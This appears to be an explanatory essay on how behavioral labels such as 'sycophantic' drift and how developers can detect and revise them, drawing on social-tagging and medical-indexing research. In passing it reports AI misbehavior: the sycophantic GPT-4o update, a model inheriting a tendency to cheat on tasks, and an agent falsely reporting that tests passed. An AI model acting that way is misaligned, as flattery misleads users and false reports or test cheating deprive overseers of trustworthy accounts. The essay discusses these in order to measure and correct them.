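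In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching such principles to older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

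This suggests that a list of labeled cases alone is a weak way to teach a term. A model trained to avoid praising bad haiku might still praise bad business plans. Documents that explain why false praise harms people could give it a reason that applies to both. This is an inference, because the study tested broad ethical conduct, not the definition of a single label.

Model spec midtraining, a method from 2026, trains a model on documents about a specification after general pretraining and before training on example conversations. The model can then learn the explanation of a term before it sees examples. This order is sensible, but it also means an old definition can influence how the model interprets everything it learns afterward.

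Suppose a developer has trained a model on a definition of "sycophantic" that covers only abandoned answers and undeserved praise, and later expands it to include encouraging rash decisions. The developer can edit the public document in minutes, but then has to find every explanatory document, story and ranked reply that relies on the old definition. Any explanations left unchanged will still train the model on the old meaning, and the old rankings may still reward encouragement of rash decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind updates to the Model Spec.

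Other training signals can also overpower a definition that hasn't changed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released the faulty GPT-4o update. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A clearer definition would have helped people recognize the problem without correcting the reward.

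### Why old behavior may persist

OpenAI aims to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of the present, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that these provisional targets could nevertheless shape much more capable models, through four kinds of inertia:

- **Direct inertia** comes from training new models on text that older models wrote. In one experiment, researchers prompted a model to cheat on tasks, kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it didn't cheat, and trained another model on that reasoning. The second model still picked up a tendency to cheat.
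- **Institutional inertia** comes from the cost of reopening internal agreements, rebuilding training pipelines and risking unfamiliar failures. Staff may also be attached to rules they helped write.
- **User-and-developer inertia** arises because people get used to a model's manner, and companies build software that depends on what it will refuse. Forethought cites the difficulty OpenAI had in dropping GPT-4o.
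- **Norm-setting inertia** arises when the public comes to expect certain behavior. If people expect AI models to be politically impartial, a company or government that wants a partisan one will face more resistance.

Forethought argues that each of these sources of inertia has limits. Developers can probably overcome direct inertia for a narrow, easily noticed behavior by creating training data against it, but broad attitudes may be harder to change. AI assistance might make specifications easier to rewrite, though people may not trust a possibly misaligned model to help. Users and software depend only on behavior they already encounter, so developers have more freedom to shape behavior in new uses. Public expectations may weaken if many companies train models that behave differently.

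The argument is about behavior and applies only indirectly to labels. A future developer could adopt a better definition of "sycophantic" and still train on millions of replies that an older model wrote under the old definition. If those replies never contain the word, searching for it and correcting its definition would leave much of the old behavior in the data.

Forethought recommends preparing alternatives before they're needed, including draft specifications, training data and tests. It also advises developers to take extra care at "wet cement" moments, when a new ability has no settled rules. Developers face one when they decide how an AI agent should treat people other than its user. If the agent negotiates a price, for example, they have to decide whether a bluff counts as deception, which will be easier before thousands of businesses depend on the answer.

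### The risk of convenient definitions

Making terms easy to revise also creates a risk that developers will redefine a problem instead of fixing it. A developer whose model flatters too much can retrain it or narrow the definition of flattery until the model passes. Narrowing the definition is easier and may also please users who like the flattery. OpenAI says that when training teaches behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec, it changes either the behavior or the document. Sometimes the document is wrong, but a developer could use the same procedure to excuse a bad model.

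In 2025, thezvi worried that whoever holds the highest level of authority in the Model Spec, then called "Platform", can change the rules below it. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed that level "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously had equal authority. Because the meaning changed along with the name, someone who replaced "Platform" with "Root" in an old copy would get the rules wrong.

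OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change by making it explicit. It wants the Model Spec to be revisable without becoming "an unstable moving target". Publication helps outsiders notice a new definition, but they also need to know how it affects the results. In the invented example, dropping encouragement of rash decisions from the definition would lower the sycophancy score from 10 to 7 percent. Reporting both scores for the same replies would show that the model hadn't improved.

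The two worries can largely be reconciled, because a developer can make changes easy to carry out but hard to hide. How hard a term is to change should depend on what it protects. "Sycophantic" will probably need frequent adjustment as people find new cases, and mistakes can usually be corrected. "Mass surveillance", which appears in OpenAI's red-line principles, should be much harder to narrow, especially when a customer wants permission for something the current meaning forbids.

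## Detecting drift

Developers can look for drift most easily by tracking how often labelers use a label, but this frequency can change for three reasons. If the share of replies labeled "sycophantic" rises from 2 to 3 percent in a year, the model may have become more sycophantic, the labelers may have become stricter, or someone may have widened the written definition.

Relabeling old replies helps separate these causes. If today's labelers find more sycophancy in last year's replies than labelers found at the time, the labeling has changed, because the replies are the same. The developer can then ask today's labelers to apply last year's guidelines. If the extra cases disappear, the new definition explains them, and if they remain, the labelers' own judgment has probably shifted. Researchers studying tagging sites have had to rely on less direct signs, because they can't have Del.icio.us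 users retag web pages from 2005.

### How much a tag reveals

*Understanding the Efficiency of Social Tagging Systems using Information Theory* (Chi and Mytkowicz, 2008) measures how well tags on Del.icio.us singled out documents. The measure uses entropy (*H*), which is average uncertainty, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

*H*(*D*) is the uncertainty about which document a random bookmark points to, and *H*(*D*|*T*) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the tag. The difference, called mutual information, is what the tag reveals about the document:

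*I*(*D*;*T*) = *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D*|*T*)

Imagine a site with four equally popular pages, two tagged "recipes" and two tagged "travel". Without a tag, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A searcher who knows the tag has two pages left to choose from, or 1 bit, so the tag provides 1 bit of information. The table compares this site with two later versions of it:

| State of the site | Uncertainty without the tag | Uncertainty with the tag | Information from the tag |
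|---|---|---|---|
| Four pages, two per tag | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Eight pages, four per tag | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Eight pages, with the wrong tag on a quarter of each page's bookmarks | 3 bits | 2.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

When the site doubles in size, each tag returns twice as many pages but still narrows the search by half, so it provides as much information as before. If people also tag less consistently, the tag provides very little information.

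Chi and Mytkowicz collected data on nearly 10 million documents and 140,000 users, up to late summer 2006. The uncertainty left after choosing a tag rose throughout, and mutual information fell steeply. They plotted these results but did not state the values. As the example shows, a growing collection can by itself explain the rise in uncertainty, but not necessarily the fall in mutual information.

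*Augmented Social Cognition*, by Chi, Pirolli and colleagues, gives part of the explanation: the entropy of the tags stopped rising around mid-2005 although the number of different tags kept growing, so people must have been concentrating on tags that were already popular. Chi and Mytkowicz suspected that the site's tag suggestions were the cause and proposed asking users for words that weren't on the popular list.

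Users also began adding more tags to each item. The calculation breaks every bookmark into single tags, so it doesn't measure how well combinations of tags identify a page. Someone who searches for "recipes" and "vegan" together may find a page that neither tag would single out. The curve therefore probably overstates how much harder it became to search Del.icio.us.

Growth doesn't always make tags less informative. Oh and Monge applied similar measures to nanoHUB, a site where researchers share material on nanotechnology, in *The Functionality of Social Tagging as a Communication System* (2013). They followed all 13,972 uses of tags over 34 months. By the end, the site had 896 tags and 1,937 tagged resources. The uncertainty left after choosing a tag rose at first, then fell as people introduced more tags. Choosing the right tag became harder over the same period. The site was small and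 specialized, and the formula was somewhat different, but the result suggests that new tags can offset the effect of growth.

A developer could track the mutual information between a behavioral label and simple facts about each reply, such as whether it praises the user or abandons an earlier answer. If labelers start applying "sycophantic" to almost anything, the label will predict those facts less well, and the mutual information will fall. The drop would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the labelers or the replies.

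### How people's own vocabularies change

*Reuse, Temporal Dynamics, Interest Sharing, and Collaboration in Social Tagging Systems* (Santos-Neto, Condon and colleagues, 2013) analyzed more than 700,000 users of Del.icio.us and two sites for academic references. On a typical day, 77 to 86 percent of the tags in use had appeared on the same site before. Individual users kept adding new tags, but for half of them, the ranking of their tags by frequency moved rapidly toward its final order within the first 100 days.

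This stability comes partly from the method. Each ranking included everything the person had tagged so far, so later rankings were bound to resemble the final one. A change in habits after three years would barely affect a ranking that still counted all the earlier tags. To detect drift, a developer should compare separate periods, such as this month and the same month last year, instead of cumulative totals.

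One person can change a community's vocabulary overnight. *Nurturing Tagging Communities* (Sen, 2009) describes a case on the film site MovieLens, where 20 people had used the tag "notable nudity" 30 times in three months. Between 1 and 2 a.m. one day in September 2006, another user created nine more specific tags, such as "nudity (topless - brief)", and applied them 279 times. Over roughly the next three years, people used the new tags 1,370 times and "notable nudity" only ten times.

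The switch on MovieLens was usage drift. A developer can look for the same pattern by checking whether use of one label drops suddenly while use of others rises on similar items.

### Comparing contexts

A word can stay equally popular while its meaning changes. To detect this, researchers compare the contexts in which people use it. Halpin, Robu and Shepherd (2007) used the tags that appeared together on Del.icio.us to study what particular tags meant. With a language model, the comparison can work like this:

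1. Collect examples of the word from two periods.
2. Have the model turn each example into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the surrounding text.
3. Average the vectors for each period and measure the distance between the averages.
4. Split the examples from one period at random and measure the distance between the halves, to see how large a difference chance can produce.

The distance can be large even when a word's meaning hasn't changed. If users start asking a chatbot about taxes instead of poetry, complaints containing "sycophantic" will mention taxes, and the vectors will move. Collecting complaints from a different forum could have the same effect. Rare words can also cause false alarms, because a few unusual examples can shift the average. The fourth step helps with rare words but not with a change of subject or source.

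The useful context for a behavioral label is the text that labelers placed under it. If most replies labeled "toxic" used to be insults and most are now sarcastic, labelers may have widened the label, or the model may have stopped insulting people. The developer can look for sarcastic replies in the older data. If earlier labelers saw many of them and didn't label them "toxic", the label has probably widened.

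People often disagree about whether a meaning has changed. For *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts judged how terms in scientific texts had changed in meaning. On a set of 189 terms, they agreed only about 56 percent of the time on average (kappa 0.31). Language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the study found the models too unstable to replace human judgment. When this method raises an alarm, a developer should read examples before concluding that a meaning has changed.

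### When bad cases become rare

People may widen a category because they see fewer examples of it. In the first of seven studies in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, this share fell in steps after the first 200 dots, reaching 6 percent by dot 351. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed.

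The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, and when the number dropped abruptly. Asking people to be consistent didn't prevent it, and a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants made it about 30 percent smaller on the scale of the study's statistical model. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed their idea of blue.

Levari and colleagues also tested more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see more neutral faces as threatening. In the study closest to behavioral labeling, participants acted as an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

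By analogy, a developer that makes its model less sycophantic may cause its labelers to apply "sycophantic" more broadly. If clear cases fall from 200 to 50 in every 1,000 replies, but labelers start counting another 50 borderline replies that they used to accept, the reported number falls only from 200 to 100, and a 75 percent improvement looks like a 50 percent one.

However, the effect can reverse when people get feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online, reducing the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent, and analyzed data from 51 participants. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as before, but when the researchers told them after each dot whether they were right, they narrowed it.

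A second experiment used shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people narrow the target category. Without feedback, they widened it only if they hadn't already done the version with feedback. Lyu and colleagues connect the narrowing to older research on tasks such as baggage screening, where people miss more weapons when weapons are rare.

When misconduct is rare, labelers who regularly learn their scores on test items may therefore start to miss it, while labelers who get no feedback may start to apply the label too broadly. Neither study tested labels for AI behavior. A possible safeguard is to mix known examples into the labelers' work so that the share of clear cases stays steady, then exclude those examples when calculating the rate of misconduct. The results from the groups that saw a constant share of blue dots give some reason to expect this to work.

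### Criteria that change during grading

Labelers may also change their criteria simply because they have read more examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine professionals who build software with language models. The participants evaluated a model's attempts to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. They marked results as good or bad and used a tool called EvalGen to turn their criteria into automatic checks.

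The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but they didn't know what their criteria were until they had graded some of it. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and saw two forms of it. Participants added criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two people initially failed any result containing something that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

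This second form is boundary drift, and it can happen within one session. One participant hadn't considered whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag "#Nike" until both forms appeared in the results. Trying to be consistent can hide this drift. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades, even though they didn't think the output was bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if given more time, because people adapt their criteria to the output they see. The study can't confirm this, since participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. A developer can still reduce the problem by having labelers practice on a varied sample, revising the guidelines, and then starting the official labeling from scratch.

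Later tools are designed for criteria that develop during the work. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring rules by comparing outputs within and between score groups. The rules have to cover every item, including unusual ones, so they become more complicated as the data become more varied.

Drift can also occur when the labeler is a model that is still learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes how a model may apply an unchanged criterion differently as training continues. Its proposed measure of this drift is one minus the correlation between the model's current and original scores for the same replies, but nobody has validated it. The measure also misses uniform shifts. If a model adds one point to every score, the correlation remains perfect and the measured drift is zero, even though more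 replies now pass any fixed threshold.

### Relabeling a frozen sample

An anchor set provides a more direct test. In the opening example, the share of replies labeled "sycophantic" rose from 2 to 3 percent. A year ago, the developer set aside a random sample of 1,000 replies, and labelers marked 20 of them as sycophantic. Labelers now judge the same replies again without seeing the old labels, and they mark 28, including all of the original 20.

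If the labelers were only inconsistent, each change would be as likely to remove the label as to add it. The probability that all eight changes would go in the same direction would then be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items whose label changed.

The rate on the frozen replies rose by 8 in 1,000, so boundary drift explains about 0.8 percentage points of the one-point rise. The other 0.2 could be a real change in the model or chance. The estimate is rough because it depends on only eight replies. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.6 points, so drift could explain anywhere from about a third of the rise to all of it.

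The developer has to store the verdict on each reply, because the total alone isn't enough for this test. If 14 replies had gained the label and 6 had lost it, the number of positives would still have risen from 20 to 28, but the *p*-value would be about 0.12.

Small anchor sets can easily miss drift, since a *p*-value below 0.05 requires at least six changed labels, even if all the changes are in the same direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, shows the problem. Two annotators judged whether examples were annoying, and each unknowingly labeled 80 of them twice. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 percent between two batches labeled on different days. But only two of that annotator's repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which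 gives a *p*-value of 0.5.

Including more borderline cases makes the test more sensitive. If a certain kind of borderline reply makes up 5 percent of all replies, and labelers have changed their minds about 16 percent of them, this adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about 8 changed labels, while a sample of 500 borderline replies would contain about 80. The developer has to multiply the share of changed labels in the borderline sample by 5 percent to estimate the effect on the overall rate.

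Some labels may be too unstable for small differences to mean much. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function. When the expert repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels differed in every myth. A study of one expert reading myths is weak evidence about AI labelers. Still, before interpreting a change as drift, a developer should measure how much labels vary when the same material is labeled again, which could be done by relabeling part of the anchor set after a few weeks.

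### Renewing the anchor set

An anchor set gradually stops resembling what the model does. A sample of chatbot replies from before the model could run software won't include a false report that a test passed. Labelers could disagree or change their minds about whether such reports are "deceptive" without changing how they label anything in the set. Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues added criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, but a frozen sample can't include kinds of failure that didn't exist when the developer drew it.

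Repeated use also weakens the test. Labelers may remember the items and repeat their old answers, especially if the same few people label them each time. If a developer trains a model labeler on the anchor set, the model may reproduce those labels while its judgments of other replies change.

The developer could replace 200 of the 1,000 replies each year. Labelers should judge the outgoing and incoming replies in the same session so that the old and new sets share a baseline. Keeping a small core of replies permanently is also worthwhile, because it allows comparisons across several years. If the boundary moves by 0.3 points a year, each annual comparison may find nothing significant, although the total after five years is 1.5 points.

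Anchor sets are equally useful when the labeler is a model. Researchers discovered unannounced changes to Perspective by using it to rescore old prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing an audit set at the start of a project and checking it after every model update. In its sample log, agreement with human labels starts at a kappa of 0.61. It falls to 0.58 after an update, which still passes the check, and then to 0.53 after a change in numerical precision, which triggers a warning.

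### What a frozen labeler can hide

A developer might try to avoid drift by using one model labeler and never updating it, which can make labels extremely consistent. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labeled 1,000 texts twice, and the two rounds agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99). The model agreed notably less with human labelers.

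The instructions have to stay the same too. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could significantly change a model's labels, especially on tasks that require interpretation.

Freezing everything also hides norm drift. If people come to judge sycophancy more harshly, the frozen labeler will keep flagging the same cases, and its severity scores will still reflect the old standard. Adding more models may not help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgment.

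Updating the written definition may not be enough either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for judging replies in 1,000 health conversations, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. It reversed only 16.8 percent of its verdicts on one model's replies and 32.2 percent on another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, and newer judges may do better. Still, a developer should confirm that a new definition changes the verdicts it was meant to change.

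To detect norm drift, the developer has to survey people repeatedly about the replies in the anchor set, asking separately whether the label applies to each reply and whether the behavior is acceptable. If 60 percent accept a certain kind of sycophantic reply one year and only 35 percent do the next, while their answers about the label stay the same, the norm has moved but the label's boundary has not. Respondents should come from the same population each time, because a change in who is asked could produce the same result without anyone changing their mind.

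## Changing a label that is already in use

A developer that discovers drift or wants a better definition has to change a label that its datasets, models, filters and past results already use. The amount of work depends on the kind of change. In this table, "sycophantic" initially covers both undeserved praise and giving up a correct answer. The entries are deductions from how labels work, not experimental results.

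| Change | Old data | Trained models | Filters | Past measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "sycophantic" to "people-pleasing" | Link the old name to the new one | Keep using the old token behind the new name | Update software that looks for the old name | Still valid under the new name |
| Merge "flattery" and "glazing" | Link both to one label | Steer with both old tokens | Combine the two verdicts | Recount the items that have either label |
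| Split "sycophantic" into "false agreement" and "flattery" | Reread every passage with the old label | Can't steer the two separately without more training | Write two policies or train two classifiers | Can't be divided without rereading |
| Widen or narrow "sycophantic" | To widen, search the passages without the label; to narrow, reread those with it | Keep the old boundary until further training | Edit the policy or retrain the classifier | Score a sample of old replies under both definitions |
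| Retire "sycophantic" | Leave it on old items and stop applying it | Still respond to it | Remove the rules that use it | End the series and record the date |

Adding two labels' past totals when merging them double-counts any reply that had both. If 600 replies have the label "flattery", 400 have "glazing" and 100 have both, the merged label applies to 900 replies, not 1,000. A developer that kept only the two totals can't calculate the merged total later.

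### Renaming a tag on AO3

AO3's wranglers rename canonical tags for several reasons. According to AO3 News (2025), they decided to change "Families of Choice" to "Found Family" to match the words fans use, "Gender Related" to "Gender Themes" to make the meaning clearer, and "Eskimo Kisses" to "Nose Nuzzling Kisses" because the old name was offensive. They may also rename a character's tags when a story reveals the character's surname. In an August 2025 interview with AO3 News, a wrangler described the procedure:

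1. Create a canonical tag with the new name.
2. Move the synonyms from the old canonical tag to the new one.
3. Remove the old tag's canonical status and make it a synonym of the new tag.

Wranglers do this by hand, and a project with many tags can take "days, weeks, even months". In the meantime, a reader who filters by the new tag presumably won't find works whose tags wranglers haven't moved yet.

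The old wording keeps working because AO3 stores what a writer typed separately from the links its filters use. The Organization for Transformative Works' *Guide* to the tag code explains that one set of links connects each work to the writer's exact tags, and another connects it to their canonical forms. Renaming changes only the second set. A story tagged "Families of Choice" still displays those words, and it appears when a reader filters by "Found Family". AO3 automatically deletes unused tags but exempts canonical tags and their synonyms, so the old name survives even if no story uses it anymore.

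Wranglers also relink tags to merge them, or to widen or narrow a filter without renaming anything. They merged "Podfic Desired" into "Podfic Welcome" by making the first a synonym of the second (a podfic is an audio recording of a fan story). In a 2026 update, AO3 placed "Alternate Universe - Radio" under "Radio", so filtering by "Radio" now returns more works. The same update removed "Corsetry" from "Clothing Kink", so that filter now returns fewer. Someone tracking the number of results could mistake either change for a change in what people write.

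An AI developer with a similar arrangement could use a program to move all the links at once, so a rename would take minutes instead of months. Agreeing on the new name could still take years, as it did with "Illegal aliens".

### The yearly revision of MeSH

The US National Library of Medicine indexes articles in MEDLINE, which makes up most of its PubMed database, with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). It revises the headings once a year and gives notice. In December 2025, NLM Technical Bulletin's *MeSH and PubMed Baseline Release Scheduled for January 2026* (2025) announced when people could download the new headings and said existing records would be updated later. For the previous revision, the library let people browse the new headings before they became the default and kept the old version available afterward. It also publishes separate machine-readable reports on replacements, merges,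 splits and deletions, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *Annual MeSH Processing for 2025* (2024).

Unlike AO3, the National Library of Medicine rewrites old records when it renames a heading. For 2003, it changed "Pineal Body" to "Pineal Gland" on every record it had indexed under the old name since 1966, according to its *Annual MEDLINE®/PubMed® Year-End Processing Activities (YEP)*. It kept the old name as an entry term, MeSH's equivalent of a synonym, so a search for either name found the same articles. But when it replaced "Anabolic Steroids" with "Anabolic Agents" for 2004, it didn't keep the old name, and people had to revise their saved searches.

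The library normally applies a heading for a new concept only to articles it indexes from then on. Shortly before it introduced "Abdominal Fat" for 2006, a search for that phrase found 5,573 records that already had MeSH headings, none of which would receive the new one. Instead, the entry for "Abdominal Fat" lists "Adipose Tissue" as the heading the library used from 1966 to 2005. History notes similarly help searchers when a synonym moves to a different heading. "Allspice" once led to the heading "Rosales" and now leads to "Pimenta", so a search that covers both periods needs both headings.

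The library occasionally makes exceptions. For 2025, it decided to add the new publication type "Scoping Review" to suitable records going back to 2020. Searchers use publication types much more than other terms, according to the National Library of Medicine (2024), which may explain the extra effort. The library also retires terms without erasing them. It no longer adds "Technical Report" and "Legislation" to new records, but both remain searchable on old ones.

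Leaving old items unlabeled is riskier in a training set than in a search index. A searcher can read the note about "Adipose Tissue", but a model will learn to treat a missing label as evidence that the label doesn't apply, unless the developer marks the old passages "not assessed".

### What a crosswalk can carry over

A crosswalk works best when two vocabularies divide things in the same way. The ICD-9 and ICD-10 systems of medical diagnosis codes often don't, partly because the first has about 14,500 codes and the second about 70,000. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) therefore uses several kinds of link:

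- **One to one:** both systems have a code for salmonella meningitis.
- **One to several alternatives:** the ICD-9 code for microscopic hematuria, or traces of blood in the urine, could correspond to any of three ICD-10 codes.
- **One to a combination:** the ICD-10 code for severe sepsis with septic shock requires two ICD-9 codes together.
- **Several to one:** ICD-9 has seven codes for a primary tuberculous infection, depending on how doctors confirmed it, while ICD-10 has one code without that detail.

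An old code may lack the detail needed to choose a new one. ICD-9 has a code for a stress fracture of "other bone", and someone who has only that code can't tell which bone broke. The mappings list the alternatives, but the user has to choose among them and may need to consult the patient's record.

Splitting a behavioral label creates the same problem. If "sycophantic" becomes "false agreement" and "flattery", a crosswalk shows only that each old passage belongs under at least one of them. A program could assign every passage to the more common label, much as the library did for 2004 when it changed "Blacks" to "African Americans" on existing records because most of them concerned the United States. If 70 percent of the old "sycophantic" passages contain only flattery and the rest only false agreement, this rule would mislabel 30 percent of them and leave "false agreement" with no examples.

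Other information can improve the guess. When the library had also indexed one of those records under a country other than the United States, it added a broader heading. AO3's wranglers can use the writers' own wording. They planned to split "Fpreg" into a tag for female pregnancy in general and one for pregnancy in relationships between women, and to sort its existing synonyms between the two. A developer that kept its labelers' comments could use them to sort some old passages.

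If the records don't show which meaning was intended, a broader label is safer than a guess. Writers had used "Sex Change" for both medical transition and forced transformations, so AO3's wranglers decided to make it a synonym of "Changes to Gender or Sex". The alternative is to check the items themselves. For 2005, the library replaced the ambiguous heading "Seals" with "Seals, Earless" on all records, then looked for records that should have had "Fur Seals" or "Sea Lions" instead.

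### What relabeling costs

Suppose a developer has a training set of 1 billion passages averaging 300 tokens each, and 0.5 percent of the passages are labeled "sycophantic".

| Change | Passages to read | Tokens to read |
|---|---|---|
| Rename, merge or retire | None | None |
| Split or narrow | 5 million | 1.5 billion |
| Widen | 1 billion | 300 billion |

Widening a label takes 200 times as much reading as narrowing it, because the new cases could be anywhere in the data. Skipping the 5 million passages that already have the label would barely reduce the work. At 30 seconds a passage, even narrowing would take one full-time worker about 20 years, so a model has to do most of the reading.

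Even so, relabeling everything should take less computation than training again, a point Dearnaley makes about GPT-4 in *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about a third as much computation to read a token as to train on it, and the labeler can be much smaller than the model being trained. Filtering the passages with a small classifier first would save more. If the classifier ruled out 90 percent of them, the main labeler would have only 30 billion tokens to read, but it would miss any relevant passages the classifier had rejected.

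Before running a full search, the developer can check a sample. If 10 of 10,000 randomly chosen unlabeled passages meet the wider definition, the developer can estimate that the whole set contains about 1 million, although the true figure could be anywhere from half to nearly twice that. If the developer widened the definition without relabeling, about one in six passages that should have the label would lack it.

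### Updating filters

A developer can change a filter quickly if it reads its definition from a written policy, but many filters don't. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) surveyed 11 moderation systems and found that only three were designed to take a policy as input. Their own model also reads a policy, and they trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorizing them.

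Rewording a prompt can change a model's verdicts, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that most labels stayed the same when two models were given more detailed instructions for labeling posts from the social network Bluesky. Most of the changes were to a related label, and "rude" and "sexual" were the least stable. A developer that edits the policy for "flattery" should therefore check related labels such as "false agreement" for unintended changes.

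A filter can also take its definition from past cases. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system developed at the social media company Xiaohongshu. One model turns a post into a structured description, and the system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each of these that is similar enough to the post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is, the post goes to a human reviewer. When the policy changes, staff update the cases and their labels but not the models.

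The researchers tested CaseLaw using a dataset of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. CaseLaw outperformed the alternatives, including fine-tuned models, under both the old and new policies. On individual categories, it reached 86.8 percent precision and 90.1 percent recall.

At 300 tokens a case, rereading the whole library would take 12 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the number needed to split the label in the training set above. But the method probably depends on the description including the details needed to apply the new policy. If the description of a chatbot reply left out the quality of the user's work, relabeling cases wouldn't help the system tell flattery from deserved praise.

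### Remedies for a trained model

The quickest remedy for a model trained on old labels is to let operators use the new name and have software convert it to the old token before it reaches the model. This is enough for a rename. After a merge, the software can steer the model away from both old tokens.

The library translates in the other direction, from a model's old labels to new ones. Its automated indexer is a neural network that learned MeSH from examples. According to NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), the indexer would keep assigning some 2025 terms for two to three months while the library retrained it. The library would then update those records to the 2026 terms. This keeps the service running during a revision, but the labels describe the subjects of articles, not conduct.

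Translation can't add a distinction the model never learned. If the model learned a single "sycophantic" token for both false agreement and lavish praise, an operator can't use that token to prevent the first and allow the second. Explaining the new meaning in the prompt may not be enough either. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave models with 1 to 12 billion parameters a few examples with the labels' meanings reversed. None of the models learned to use the reversed meanings correctly.

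By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn from examples to replace the correct answer with a particular wrong one, at least on tests of contextual understanding. Reversing a label is also more drastic than adjusting its boundary. Neither result shows whether a prompt can redefine a label that a model learned through conditioning, so a developer would have to test this directly.

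Fine-tuning can teach a model a new boundary, but the developer needs examples that follow the new definition. The library's previous indexer used a dictionary and hand-written rules, so staff could add a heading by adding an entry. The neural network has to be trained on many articles indexed with and without the new heading, but the library had fully automated its indexing in 2022 and no longer produced enough examples by hand. In 2024, it planned to assign new terms by word matching while it looked for ways to generate training data. A developer that has replaced its human labelers with a model could face the same shortage, because the model's labels follow the old definition.

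Behavioral labels may be especially difficult. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024), the indexer generally does better with organisms and diseases than with psychology and policy, where concepts overlap and human indexers had been less consistent.

There is little evidence on how well fine-tuning replaces a meaning learned in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues found that labels worked less well when introduced late, but they were adding labels, not redefining them. As a check, Dearnaley suggests having the model retag a sample of its pretraining data and comparing its tags with the classifier's. If a fine-tuned model still tags undeserved praise as "sycophantic" after the definition has narrowed to false agreement, the old meaning has survived.

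Waiting for the next pretraining run is the slowest remedy, but the model can then learn the new definition from the start. Before that run, the developer has to relabel the old passages and check any text that earlier models wrote, so that neither carries over the old definition. None of the pretraining studies compared a model trained on revised labels with one fine-tuned to use them, so it's unclear how much better retraining would work. Until the next run, a developer can use translation for simple changes and fine-tuning to try out new definitions.

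The library's indexer also has an input that resembles a version marker for labels. NLM Technical Bulletin's *MTIX* (2024) explains that the network learns from the year the library indexed each article, as well as the year of publication. In principle, the indexing year lets the network separate older indexing habits from newer ones. The library doesn't report how much this helps, but researchers could measure it by training the same network without the indexing year.

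### A record for each label

Anyone who changes a label needs to know what it meant before and why. An entry in the MeSH browser can include a definition, notes on use, synonyms, a history note and the headings the library previously used for the concept. CaseLaw stores a reason with each past decision, and recording reasons would be equally useful for borderline cases.

The record should also show who or what applied each label, so that people can trace sudden changes in the counts. One PubMed user noticed that the library used some headings, including "United Kingdom", much less after it automated indexing. The user couldn't tell whether human indexers had overused them or the software was underusing them, and the library had not yet done a formal analysis.

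A behavioral label needs at least the six fields below. The example is an invented record for one of the labels created by splitting "sycophantic".

| Field | Example for "false agreement" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The model gives up a correct answer because the user objected, without a good reason to change it |
| Borderline cases | Applies if the model accepts a plainly bad argument; doesn't apply if it acknowledges the user's doubts but keeps its answer |
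| Date | In use from March 1, 2027 |
| Labeler version | The name and version of the labeling model, with the exact policy text it received |
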